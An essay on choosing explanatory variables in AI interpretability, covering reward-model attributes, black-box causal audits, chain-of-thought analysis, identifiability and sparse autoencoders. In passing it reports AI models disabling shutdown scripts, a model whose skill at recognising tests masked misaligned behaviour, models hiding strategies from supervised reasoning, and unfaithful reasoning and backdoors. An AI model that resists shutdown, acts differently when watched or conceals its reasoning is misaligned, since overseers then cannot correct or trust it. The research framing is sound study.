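*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) measures how much an attribute such as helpfulness or positive sentiment changes the score that a reward model gives a reply. Developers use these scores to train chatbots to produce better replies. The method uses only texts and scores, so it doesn't require access to the reward model's internals.

Comparing the average scores of replies with and without the attribute won't do, because the two groups may also differ in length, spelling or formatting. The quantity of interest is the average treatment effect,

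ATE = E[*R*(*x*, *y*(1)) − *R*(*x*, *y*(0))],

where *R* is the score, *x* is the prompt, and *y*(1) and *y*(0) are replies that differ only in the attribute. Such pairs hardly ever occur naturally, so Reber and colleagues told a language model, GPT-4o, to rewrite each reply, changing the attribute and nothing else.

GPT-4o changed other things anyway, and nearly always corrected typos. In one test, the attribute was whether a film review began with a vowel. One review that began with a vowel and was full of typos scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and fixed the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. Fixing the typos caused the rise, but comparing these two versions would attribute it to the change of first letter. GPT-4o then rewrote the rewrite to begin with a vowel again. This version also had no typos and scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives an effect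 of zero.

To see why this works, suppose that the score is a sum of *g*(*w*), which depends on the attribute *w*, and *e*(ξ), which depends on the features ξ that a rewrite might accidentally change. For a text that starts with *w* = 1:

original − first rewrite = *g*(1) − *g*(0) + *e*(ξ₀) − *e*(ξ₁)

second rewrite − first rewrite = *g*(1) − *g*(0) + *e*(ξ₂) − *e*(ξ₁)

In the second line, GPT-4o produced both texts. If its accidental changes follow the same distribution in both directions, the last two terms cancel on average. They generally don't cancel in the first line, because GPT-4o hasn't rewritten the original.

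The proof relies on that assumption about accidental changes. It also assumes that the score is a sum, so that a typo lowers the score of a positive review as much as that of a negative one. Either assumption could be false. GPT-4o might lengthen replies when making them more helpful and shorten them when making them less helpful. Then a second rewrite wouldn't cancel the effect of length. But whether the added length is an error depends on whether extra information is part of being helpful. Reber and colleagues point out that "more helpful" and "more helpful, providing additional relevant information" are instructions to change different attributes.

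They tested the method by adding typos to an increasing share of the words in reviews that began with a vowel. The estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero, as it should, while the estimates from one rewrite and from simple averages became increasingly negative. In another test, they replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier and varied how strongly length was correlated with positive sentiment across samples of 9,374 reviews. The simple averages changed a lot, the estimates from one rewrite were near zero but drifted downwards as the correlation grew, and the estimate from two rewrites stayed steady near zero.

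For several leading reward models, simple averages gave much larger estimates than RATE of the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness. The supposed preference of reward models for long replies may therefore result mostly from how people measured it. RATE is also cheap to run, since rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

Hardly anyone would disagree about whether a review starts with a vowel, so these tests show that a second rewrite can remove a bias, but not that what GPT-4o labels helpful matches what people consider helpful. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that rewrite quality has no ground truth and call it "a subjective judgment", though they found it fairly easy to judge by reading the results.

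### Unsupervised methods

Defenders of the subjectivity view argue that sparse autoencoders and clustering still depend on human judgment, even though nobody tells them which concepts to find. People make the judgment earlier, when they choose the data, the way to represent them, and the constraints that the results must satisfy, such as sparsity, statistical independence or a measure of distance. They also judge whether those choices were reasonable, by checking the results on cases where they already know what to expect. Freedman joked about this as the "conservation of rabbits", meaning that nobody can pull a rabbit out of a hat without first putting one in. Restrictions on the alignment map in causal abstraction are another example, since without them any algorithm can fit any network.

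The reply is correct, but it matters where the judgment is made. A researcher who defines sycophancy and then trains a probe for it can only find sycophancy or fail to find it. Someone who sets a sparsity penalty hasn't chosen which concepts will appear, so the results can be surprising, as when Michaud and colleagues found a cluster of predictions that continued numerical sequences. Other researchers can also change the penalty or the data and check whether the same units reappear.

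### Better and worse definitions

Some choices of variables can be better founded than others even if every definition involves judgment, and the view's defenders don't claim otherwise. They call a choice arbitrary only until someone ties it to human judgments that others can reproduce, and they still expect researchers to test and reject hypotheses stated in the chosen variables. Freedman also believed that researchers could use fieldwork and good sense to tell good assumptions from bad ones.

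Reproducibility is a low standard, however. Anyone can count the vowels in a prompt and get the same answer, but the count would explain very few refusals. According to *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, Hernán and Woodward both set a stricter standard by requiring that interventions on the variable be well defined.

Researchers can partly test this. *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* quotes a suggestion by Yanovski and colleagues, who note that a trial can't assign people to lose weight, only to treatments that might make them lose it. If several treatments that work through different mechanisms bring similar improvements in health, crediting the weight loss itself becomes more reasonable.

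The same test would work for a chatbot. Suppose researchers remove the alarming tone from a set of prompts in three ways: by hand, with a language model and with a dictionary of synonyms. If refusals fall by 19, 20 and 21 percentage points, "alarming tone" behaves like a single variable. If they fall by 20, 11 and 2 points, the three methods are probably changing different things, and the researchers should split the variable or define it more narrowly. People wrote the definition, but the chatbot's behaviour determines whether the results agree. The results could still agree because of a shared side effect, such as making every prompt shorter. Two researchers who mean different things by "truthful" could also both pass the test, because a model's behaviour may depend on both properties.

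## The view that access should decide

A researcher with several workable definitions of a variable still has to pick one. Some people would base the choice on what the researcher can measure and change. An outsider who sees only a chatbot's text would then explain its refusals through words and sentences, while a developer who has the weights could use neurons or directions.

### Three claims about access

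"Access should decide" can mean that investigators should begin with the questions their access lets them answer. It can also mean that they should state their answers in variables they can measure and change, or that access limits which answers they have good grounds to give.

The claim about evidence is hard to deny, since someone who has seen only text can't show that a particular neuron caused a refusal. But this doesn't mean that no neuron did, or that an explanation in terms of words is the right one. The claim about priorities doesn't determine which variables to use either, because a lab can study refusal in small open models for convenience and still explain it with any variables it chooses.

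The claim about variables is the controversial one, and few people defend it outright. Campbell comes close, proposing that we prefer variables that people can currently manipulate. Woodward gives feasibility only some weight, and his definition of causation allows interventions that nobody can carry out. The interpretability researchers discussed below make arguments about priorities or evidence, though they sometimes sound as if they hold the claim about variables.

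### The case for letting access set the variables

One argument for choosing variables by access is that explanations should be testable. Researchers can't check an explanation that uses a variable nobody can measure or change, and an explanation that can't fail a test is worth little.

Another argument is that people usually want an explanation to help them choose among the actions available to them. Suppose a shop runs a customer-service bot on another company's model. The shop can reword the bot's instructions, filter customers' messages or switch to a different model. If two explanations of the bot's refusals predict the same result for each of these actions, the shop should do the same thing whichever is true. It makes no difference to the shop whether an alarming word causes a refusal through the late MLP blocks or through attention heads.

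The argument from use works only if the predictions cover everything the shop cares about. One explanation might be that the bot refuses because of the word "kill", and another that it refuses because of an internal estimate of harm, which the word raises. Both predict that filtering out the word will reduce refusals of this month's messages. Their predictions differ for next month's messages, which may raise the same estimate with other words. The argument from testing is also incomplete, because an unmeasured variable can still affect measured ones.

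The physicist Percy Bridgman took the argument from testing much further in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), where he held that a concept means only the set of operations by which people apply it. Measuring a field with a rod and measuring the distance to a star with light are different operations, so strictly speaking they define two concepts of length. This view, called operationalism, owed a lot to Einstein, who had asked how anyone could tell whether two distant events were simultaneous. Critics such as the philosopher Carl Hempel objected that it creates too many concepts and makes it impossible to improve a measurement. If every new thermometer defines its own kind of temperature, no thermometer can be more accurate than another. Under operationalism, a chatbot's "refusal as counted by a list of stock phrases" and "refusal as judged by a careful reader" would be separate variables,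 and the list could never be a bad measure of refusal.

### Pragmatic interpretability

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2025) explain why the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team now starts from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI and chooses a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress on the problem. It tries the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and moves to more complicated ones only when those fail.

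One of their cases concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, solving a series of maths problems in a computer terminal. When warned that the machine would shut down before it had finished, the model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which could look like a drive for self-preservation. Methods that use internals took a lot of compute on such a large model, so the team read its reasoning instead. The reasoning suggested that the model was confused about which of two conflicting instructions took priority. When the team stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied, and the team ended the investigation there.

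The explanatory variable in this case is whether the prompt ranks the two instructions. The team tried it early because it was easy to test, and accepted it because changing it had the predicted effect. The explanation may not extend to other models. Palisade, a research organisation, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt. Nanda and colleagues guess at the reason but say they can't really investigate it because those models are closed.

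Internal access was essential in another of their examples, Anthropic's audit of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0%, because it had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for test recognition from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had computed the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The direction might also have carried something related to misalignment, and so produced the bad behaviour itself. Nanda and colleagues doubt that this happened here, but recommend checking for it.

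The team's experience with sparse autoencoders changed how they judge units. They spent much of 2024 on these tools and measured progress mainly by how accurately a small number of features could reconstruct the activations. They say they learned far more from specific tasks. For example, they had predicted that probes built on these features would work better on unfamiliar data, and this was mostly false. They still recommend sparse autoencoders for finding things nobody thought to look for, but they recommend building a dataset when researchers already know what they want to study.

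Nanda and colleagues accept a modest version of the claim about priorities. They say their access to frontier models, training data and computing power affects which projects they take on, but they mostly leave this out of their argument. The post doesn't imply that an explanation must use accessible variables. One of their examples of a testable claim is that a single direction mediates refusal. This claim is about an internal variable, but the way to test it is to erase the direction and observe how the model behaves.

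They do ask researchers to support their findings with results that make sense outside interpretability. In their view, showing that a steering vector increases blackmail is better evidence than showing that a sparse autoencoder feature seems to represent test recognition. This rule is about evidence, so researchers who follow it can still explain the blackmail with any variables they like.

Tan (2024), in *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, had already argued for starting from questions about a whole system and trying several approaches to each. Tan compares this with testing which treatments help patients, rather than working out what every gene does. Lack of access had little to do with Tan's position, since Tan worked on open models. Tan found their internals too messy for existing theories, and found little of interest when looking for refusal circuits in one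 of them, Gemma-2b.

### Explanations that people can act on

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, want the field to judge its work by actionability. They call work actionable if its findings guide actions towards goals outside interpretability. They score this by how precisely the work specifies an action and how much evidence there is that the action helps. A paper that says only that its results could inform safety research scores low on both. A method for editing a model's weights scores high if its developers built it on a finding about MLP blocks and showed that the edits work.

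Researchers also have to compare their methods with ordinary alternatives. Orgad and colleagues cite the AxBench benchmark, on which prompting and further training often steered models better than interpretability methods did. An explanation in terms of directions has no practical advantage for fixing a model's behavior if the fix it leads to works less well than an extra sentence in the prompt.

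Whether an explanation is actionable depends on who will use it. A developer may want to know which training examples to remove, while a policymaker may want a summary of how the whole system behaves. In one example, a radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, and learns little from a map of active pixels. The audience's needs therefore influence the choice of variables, and those needs may not match its level of access. A hospital with all the weights of its diagnostic model would still want an explanation in terms of fluid and collapsed lung tissue.

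Orgad and colleagues treat limited access as a barrier to overcome. Most methods need weights and activations, but many of the models that raise the greatest safety concerns are proprietary. They question whether anyone could find a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, through black-box testing alone. They also say that nobody can yet make credible claims about the absence of dangerous mechanisms, even in models whose weights are public. These claims about evidence count against restricting explanations to variables that outsiders can reach, because a backdoor might be the variable an auditor needs.

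### Explaining a model through its outputs

*Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2020) presents a method for auditors who can submit inputs to a model and read its outputs but can't see inside it. Sani and colleagues studied image classifiers. The usual methods for explaining these models report which pixels mattered, but theirs uses large-scale features such as the shape of a bird's wing.

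They give two reasons for preferring large-scale features to pixels. Changing one background pixel makes no difference to the output, but placing the subject against a different background can change it completely. Large-scale features are also more likely to be things that people in the relevant field can manipulate. Neither reason depends on access. Anyone who can submit an image can also edit its pixels, so the pixels are at least as accessible as the features.

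Let *Y* be the true label of an image, such as whether the patient has pneumonia. The label influences the features *Z*, the features determine the pixels *X*, and the model computes its output *Ŷ* from the pixels:

*Y* → *Z* → *X* → *Ŷ*.

The features can also influence one another. An auditor has to choose which features to record and may miss some that matter. A missed feature can be a confounder, meaning that it affects both a recorded feature and the output, so the two correlate even though the recorded feature doesn't affect the output.

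To deal with this, Sani and colleagues use the Fast Causal Inference algorithm (FCI). It starts by linking every pair of variables. It removes a link when a statistical test finds that the two variables are independent, either outright or once the values of some other variables are known. The pattern of the remaining links then restricts which way the causal arrows can point. Between a feature and the output, the algorithm can report:

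- *Z* → *Ŷ*: the feature is a cause of the output.
- *Z* ↔ *Ŷ*: the feature is not a cause, and something unrecorded influences both.
- *Z* o→ *Ŷ*: the feature may be a cause, but an unrecorded common cause could also explain the link.

The auditor tells the algorithm in advance that the output can't change what is in the image. The method also assumes that two variables that look independent have no causal link of the relevant kind. This assumption fails if two effects exactly cancel each other.

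Sani and colleagues first tested the method on artificial images containing circles, triangles, and horizontal and vertical bars. They built a classifier whose output depended only on the two kinds of bar, and it was right about 78% of the time. Then they left the horizontal bars out of the data they gave FCI. Images with horizontal bars contained triangles more often, so triangles correlated with the classifier's output even though it didn't depend on them.

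FCI got this right because the data included circles. In images without a horizontal bar, a circle raised the probability of a triangle from about 12% to 33%, according to the equation that generated the images. If triangles affected the output, images with circles would therefore have different outputs on average. They didn't, so triangles were not a cause, and their correlation with the output had to come from something nobody had recorded. FCI reported this as triangle ↔ output, and it reported vertical bars as a possible cause. The argument from testing has a gap here, because the data showed that some variable like horizontal bars existed even though the auditor had no measurements of them.

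Their first real dataset had 11,788 photographs of birds, with labels for 312 attributes. They grouped the species into nine classes, balanced the classes, which left 3,538 photographs, and merged the attributes into 26. A standard image network classified 87% of the test photographs correctly. When they ran FCI on 50 resampled versions of the data, wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape appeared most consistently as causes or possible causes. Wing colour and tail pattern had much less support.

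The second dataset contained 120 chest X-rays from patients with pneumonia and 120 in which radiologists had reported no findings. The features were seven findings from the radiologists' reports, and the network reached 75% accuracy on 55 test images. Across 100 resampled versions, FCI consistently linked the output to infiltration, effusion (fluid around the lung) and atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), but not to masses or nodules.

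Sani and colleagues find these results reassuring because the three findings are clinically relevant to pneumonia. But an audit is meant to catch models that rely on irrelevant things, so a plausible result shouldn't count as confirmation. The X-ray design is also weak because every control image had no findings. Any finding in the sample therefore marked a patient with pneumonia, and it could correlate with the network's output even if the network didn't use it. FCI allowed for this in part, since it sometimes classified the three findings as causes and sometimes only as possible causes.

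In the bird study, the method had an advantage over pixel-based explanations. Two popular tools, LIME and SHAP, highlighted the bird's body but could not separate wing shape from wing pattern, because both occupy the same pixels.

FCI was applied here to a fixed set of images, but an auditor who can submit images can also run experiments. Sani and colleagues describe how Google's image-labelling service labelled a thermometer a "gun" when a dark-skinned hand held it. After someone edited the skin to a light colour, the label changed to "monocular". Editing one image tests the suspected cause directly, though it can't show how general the effect is. Sani and colleagues acknowledge that experiments may be more informative where possible.

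They also looked for ways to extract the features automatically but found none that suited their purpose. The more a method relied on the data alone, the less meaningful its features were to people. Access determined which algorithm they could run, but people still had to choose which features to record. The researchers conclude that human judgment may be indispensable for that choice.

### Sentences of reasoning as units

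Many recent models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. When users can see this text, it gives outsiders more to analyze than the answer alone. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) propose dividing the text into sentences and measuring how each one affects the rest.

They argue that most interpretability methods examine how a network produces a single token, which is too fine-grained for a model that draws on thousands of its own earlier tokens. They also consider a sentence more coherent than a token and less likely than a paragraph to mix several steps. In a shorter account of the work, Bogdan and Macar add that there are usually 10 to 30 times fewer sentences than tokens, and that each sentence often makes a single point.

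They studied a 14-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek R1 family on ten difficult maths problems, each of which it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they kept one correct and one incorrect chain of thought. The 20 chains averaged 144 sentences.

To measure the importance of a sentence *S*, they let the model continue 100 times from the point just before *S* and 100 times from the point just after it. In the continuations from before *S*, the model writes some other sentence *T* in its place. They discard the cases where *T* means nearly the same as *S*, and compare the final answers:

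importance(*S*) = *D*(*p*‖*q*) = the sum over all answers *a* of *p*(*a*) ln [*p*(*a*) / *q*(*a*)],

where *p* is the distribution of answers after a different sentence and *q* is the distribution after *S*. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and the right one appears 30% of the time without *S* and 80% of the time with it. The importance of *S* is then 0.3 ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.2), or about 0.58. If *S* made no difference, it would be zero.

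Earlier work used a simpler measure, in which researchers interrupt the model after each sentence and make it answer at once. That measure ranks sentences that carry out calculations highest, while the resampling measure gives the top rank to sentences that make a plan or express doubt, such as "Wait, I made a mistake". A calculation often has little importance of its own under resampling because an earlier plan had already made it nearly certain to appear. Both measures need only text, so the same access supports two different rankings of the same sentences.

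One problem asked how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The model reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20, but the answer is 19, because the first digit, 6, is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. The model's chance of reaching the right answer fell steadily from the sixth sentence to the twelfth. In the thirteenth, it proposed converting the number to decimal first, and the chance rose sharply. Forcing an immediate answer after that sentence would not have shown its importance, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

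Bogdan and colleagues also used two methods that require internal access. In the first, they found attention heads that focus on a few earlier sentences, again mostly ones about planning, doubt or checking. In the second, they blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and measured how the predictions for later sentences changed. The results agreed only loosely with resampling. Sentences that the heads focused on tended to have larger effects on later sentences, with a rank correlation of 0.22. The correlation for blocked attention was 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences close together. Bogdan and colleagues consider the blocked-attention correlations substantial because the methods measure partly different things and resampling is noisy. With correlations this low, the methods can still disagree widely about any particular sentence.

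Resampling requires an investigator to see the chain of thought and restart the model from the middle of it, so the method is impossible if the developer hides the text or forbids restarts. It also takes a lot of computation, since testing every sentence in an average chain would require about 14,400 continuations. According to *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?*, simple probes on the model's activations can predict which sentences are important with much less computation. Internal access can therefore be useful even when the explanation refers only to visible text.

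### Whether the text reflects the computation

A sentence in a chain of thought can affect the answer without accurately describing how the model reached it. "Wait" might trigger a second attempt whether or not the network had detected an error. The chain of thought can also omit a cause of the answer, in which case studying its sentences won't reveal that cause.

Researchers have good evidence that a model's written reasoning can omit what influenced its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments by Turpin and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, in which models often based their answers on a hint in the prompt without mentioning it. It also describes work on models that keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. However, Emmons and colleagues note that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to solve the problem.

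Researchers with internal access can check more directly whether a model's written reasoning is faithful. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) used activation patching, layer by layer, to measure how much the answer depended on representations of the written reasoning. In some cases, models wrote plausible reasoning but relied on it very little. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) tracked the internal states and the visible text along a direction in the J-space, on questions from a truthfulness test. The two paths were more similar when the reasoning was faithful, particularly near the end.

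*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) proposes another comparison. The model answers a question once directly and once after writing out its reasoning, and researchers check whether the same sparse autoencoder features are active at the answer both times. A drawback is that reasoning can change how a model solves a problem. If a model can solve a problem only by writing out the steps, the active features may well differ between the two runs even when the written steps accurately describe how it reached the answer.

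*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2026) compares the role of visible reasoning in a reasoning model to that of activations in a single run of the network. It grants that visible reasoning isn't always faithful but argues that it can still reveal a lot. This is a reasonable defence of using sentences as explanatory variables, as long as nobody assumes that a sentence matters because of its literal meaning. That assumption is easier to check with internal access, so outsiders who rely on the text depend partly on tests that other people have run, often on other models.

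### Objections and replies

A common complaint is that researchers will look only where measurement is easy. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to judging success by a chosen downstream measure. In the discussion under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader argued that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another reader replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. Nanda and colleagues concede that the complaint may be right and want some researchers to follow their curiosity. But they think too many already do, so the next researcher should probably be more pragmatic.

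That exchange is about priorities, where a mistake does limited harm because researchers can return to a question they postponed. Letting access decide the variables does more harm, because investigators then can't even state a hypothesis about an inaccessible one. For example, if outsiders may refer only to a model's words, they can't propose that "the refusal comes from an internal estimate of harm" and leave the test for later.

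Franklin-Hall's objection to Campbell, that the right explanation would depend on the tools of the day, also applies to interfaces. If a company stopped publishing token probabilities, the right explanation of its chatbot's refusals would change even though the network had not. A defender can reply that both explanations remain true, as Parkkinen's view of causal claims allows, and that the only change is in which is more useful. The reply works, but it turns a claim about which variables explain the network into one about what to tell a particular person.

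Useful proxies can also stop working. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. It would do very well on a test full of admissions but fail on strategic deception. Training can also make a proxy fail. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) cites work by Skaf and colleagues in which models whose written steps were supervised learned to hide a strategy from the text while still using it. Developers can easily train on a variable that investigators can easily read, but the training may not change the underlying behaviour.

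Nanda and colleagues answer that researchers should keep asking how a proxy could diverge from the real goal, and replace it when it does. This is sensible advice, but anyone who defines the variable by the proxy can't follow it. To find that a lie detector has stopped detecting lies, researchers need an idea of lying that doesn't depend on the detector. Bridgman's account of concepts has the same difficulty with a faulty thermometer.

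Finally, research can make more things measurable. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) treats unfaithful reasoning as a problem to work on rather than a reason to abandon the text as evidence. It recommends changing a step that ought to affect the solution and checking whether the answer changes as expected. It also describes training methods that encourage reasoning whose important steps influence the answer. Refusal circuits may be another example. Tan found little in Gemma-2b in 2024, while Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu traced a circuit in a Qwen model in 2026, though the difference between the models may partly explain the different results.

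Defenders of the claim about variables can rightly say that a decision due this month can't wait for better instruments. That is a good reason to act on whatever explanation is available, but not to drop the variables that nobody can measure yet. Some experimental models, such as Coconut, reason by passing vectors back into the network instead of writing sentences, so there is no reasoning text to read. Nanda and colleagues consider detecting deception in such models extremely important, but think it's hard to study productively until researchers know what these models will look like. They usually advise waiting on such problems, which makes sense only if deception is worth explaining before anyone can measure it.

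## Whether a network has one right set of units

Suppose two teams explain why a chatbot refuses a question. Each names a different circuit, and both circuits pass the same tests. If the network has one right set of units, at least one team is wrong, and better access should eventually show which. But if both circuits will always fit equally well, the teams can't choose between them by studying the network. They have to choose on other grounds, such as the purpose of the explanation, a person's judgment or what they can measure. So if there are many right sets, the case for searching for natural units is weaker, and the case for choosing units by judgment or access is stronger.

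In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if only one value of it fits the evidence under stated assumptions. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* extends the term to explanations, calling an explanation identifiable if no other passes the same tests. Two explanations count as conflicting only if they share a goal and a way of simplifying but describe different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

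Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe identifiability in terms of equivalence classes, which are groups of hypotheses that an investigator can't tell apart with the available ways of interacting with the model. The investigator may be able to identify the right class but not the right hypothesis within it. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers about the insides of models, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could be read as asserting more than the methods support. A typical example is a study that finds a circuit sufficient for a behaviour and calls it "the" circuit.

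### An exhaustive search in small networks

Because nobody can list every possible explanation of a large model, the experiments in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* used networks small enough to list almost all of them. The main task was to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. An explanation had to specify which logic gates, such as AND and OR, the network combines and which neurons implement them.

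The researchers tried two search strategies. The first started from circuits. They listed every subnetwork, ran it with the rest of the network removed, and kept those that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a surviving circuit as a logic gate, and there are often several. For example, a neuron that outputs 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one is 1, and 2 when both are 1 works as an OR gate if the threshold for "on" is 0.5, and as an AND gate if it is 1.5. They accepted a reading if every later neuron also had a gate consistent with it.

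The researchers first wrote algorithms as logical formulas equivalent to XOR, then searched for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. They accepted a match only if its interchange intervention accuracy was 100%. They reported full results for two XOR networks.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits that compute XOR alone | 85 | 59 |
| Gate-by-gate readings of those circuits | 45,543 | 114,230 |
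| Algorithms tested | 2 | 56 |
| Algorithms that matched perfectly | 2 | 4 |
| Ways of placing those algorithms in the network | 159 | 12 |

These counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. Two valid circuits can differ only by a connection that never changes the answer. The four algorithms that matched the second network are also more alike than they look. One computes "at least one input is 1" and "not both are 1", while another uses the same two neurons to compute the negations, "neither is 1" and "both are 1", which carry the same information. The other two algorithms form a similar pair with an added redundant step. The remaining differences are whether that step occurs and which of two neurons carries "at least one input is 1". The second difference may only mean that the network has a spare copy of that value.

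Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one reading of a circuit. Choosing the sparsest circuit didn't narrow the options to one either.

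Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though only up to four gates. This could matter for language models, which have to fit a huge number of tasks into the same neurons. But the researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. They accept that the problem might disappear in large language models, but say someone would have to show why.

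### Matching any algorithm to any network

The XOR searches considered only whole neurons and groups of neurons. Allowing other kinds of unit makes the problem worse. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if researchers may use any reversible alignment map, however complicated, they can match any algorithm for a task to any network that performs it. The proof has five assumptions:

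1. The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as finite texts can.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer, so no information about the input is lost.
3. At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to give each variable of the algorithm its own place, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
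5. The network solves the task.

The second and third conditions may fail in some networks. Sutter and colleagues show that the second almost certainly holds for an untrained transformer, the usual design for language models, if its activations are exact real numbers. They point to evidence that the third usually holds in practice.

A deliberately silly algorithm shows the idea of the proof. Suppose a chatbot refuses exactly the harmful requests. The algorithm sets *p* to 1 if the prompt has an odd number of letters, *h* to 1 if the prompt is harmful, and *c* to 1 if *p* = *h*. Each variable is otherwise 0. The algorithm refuses whenever *p* = *c*. A harmful prompt with an even number of letters has *p* = 0, *h* = 1 and *c* = 0, so the algorithm correctly refuses it. It is also correct in the other three cases. But according to this algorithm, changing *c* alone would reverse the chatbot's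 decision.

Since every prompt produces its own pattern of activations, an unrestricted map can act as a lookup table. It translates the activations for a prompt into two new coordinates, the value of *c* and a number that identifies the prompt. Swapping in the opposite value of *c* gives a pair of coordinates that no real prompt produces. The map has to translate this pair back into activations, and whoever builds the map is free to choose ones that make the chatbot reverse its decision. The swap then has exactly the effect that the algorithm predicts, even if the network never counts letters. The full proof builds such maps layer by layer and uses the spare neurons to record earlier variables.

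Sutter and colleagues also tested whether gradient descent can find such maps. They used the task with two pairs of objects from the original work on distributed alignment search. With rotations and similar linear maps, the score fell sharply in the third layer, which suggests that the variables are easiest to find earlier. With a flexible non-linear map, the scores were nearly perfect in every layer, so they no longer suggested where the variables were. The flexible map even scored over 80% on a network with random weights. However, it scored only around 50% for one algorithm, which copied the first object, probably because the map wasn't powerful enough.

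The results were more striking for language models, which had to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John. The algorithm's only intermediate variable was the order of the names. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights, and flexible maps scored perfectly on untrained models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but the most flexible map scored almost perfectly at every step. An untrained model doesn't satisfy the theorem's fifth assumption, so in practice the problem extends beyond the cases the theorem covers.

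An obvious response is to restrict the map, for example by requiring it to be linear. Linear maps distinguished trained from untrained models much better, and their scores rose roughly in step with the largest model's own performance. Sutter and colleagues have the intuition that this result supports linear encoding, but they can't formally justify it, and even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy. They recommend linear maps when there is good reason to think that the network encodes the relevant features linearly. Researchers had a similar debate earlier about how complicated a probe should be, and never resolved it.

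A more promising restriction is to require that the map work on new cases. The flexible maps scored poorly when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in training, as one would expect of something like a lookup table. This gives researchers a reason to reject such a map without first deciding how simple a network's encoding should be. They still have to decide which new cases count, because the same maps had passed on new sentences with familiar names.

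### Features that split

Sparse autoencoders use linear directions, but they don't produce one set of units either. In 2023, Anthropic researchers trained autoencoders of several sizes on the same small language model and found an effect called feature splitting. The autoencoder with 512 features had one feature for base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. In the one with 4,096 features, this had split into three: one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits, and one for strings that encode ordinary text.

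The sparsity penalty helps explain why features split. Let *u* be a direction shared by all base64 text and *v* a direction for digits within it, both of length one and at right angles to each other. On a base64 digit, the activations are *u* + *v*. A dictionary can reconstruct them perfectly with separate features for *u* and *v*, whose strengths total 2, or with one combined feature of strength √2 (about 1.41). A common form of the penalty adds up the strengths, so it favors the combined feature. If letters and ordinary text get combined features too, the general feature for base64 can disappear, although the network's activations still contain the shared direction.

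A single feature can also be split further. In 2025, Patrick Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions that a first one had found. The second one broke a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They concluded that sparse autoencoders don't find a canonical set of units.

Even dictionaries of the same size can disagree. Differences in level of detail can't explain this, though they might explain why dictionaries of different sizes disagree. Also in 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same data from the same model, changing only the random starting values. For dictionaries of about 131,000 features on one part of Llama 3 8B, the runs shared only about 30% of their features. The language model was identical each time, so the differences came from the autoencoders.

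Joshi and colleagues explain why a low training error can't settle which features are right. Let *r* turn activations *x* into features and *q* turn the features back into activations. The reconstruction error is ‖*x* − *q*(*r*(*x*))‖². Now take any reversible way *a* of mixing the features, and use *a*⁻¹ ∘ *r* and *q* ∘ *a* instead. The mixing cancels out:

*q*(*a*(*a*⁻¹(*r*(*x*)))) = *q*(*r*(*x*)),

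so the error is the same. One solution might have separate features for speech and music, while another blends them. The sparsity penalty rules out many mixtures, but quite different sparse dictionaries can still score about equally well.

One recommended response to feature disagreement is to use better data or stronger assumptions. For example, one variant trains on pairs of texts that differ in some concepts. If the pairs vary enough, the method provably recovers those concepts, except for their order and scale. If sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, it can't separate them. Feature disagreement is therefore partly due to insufficient evidence, which researchers can sometimes fix.

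### One algorithm behind different circuits

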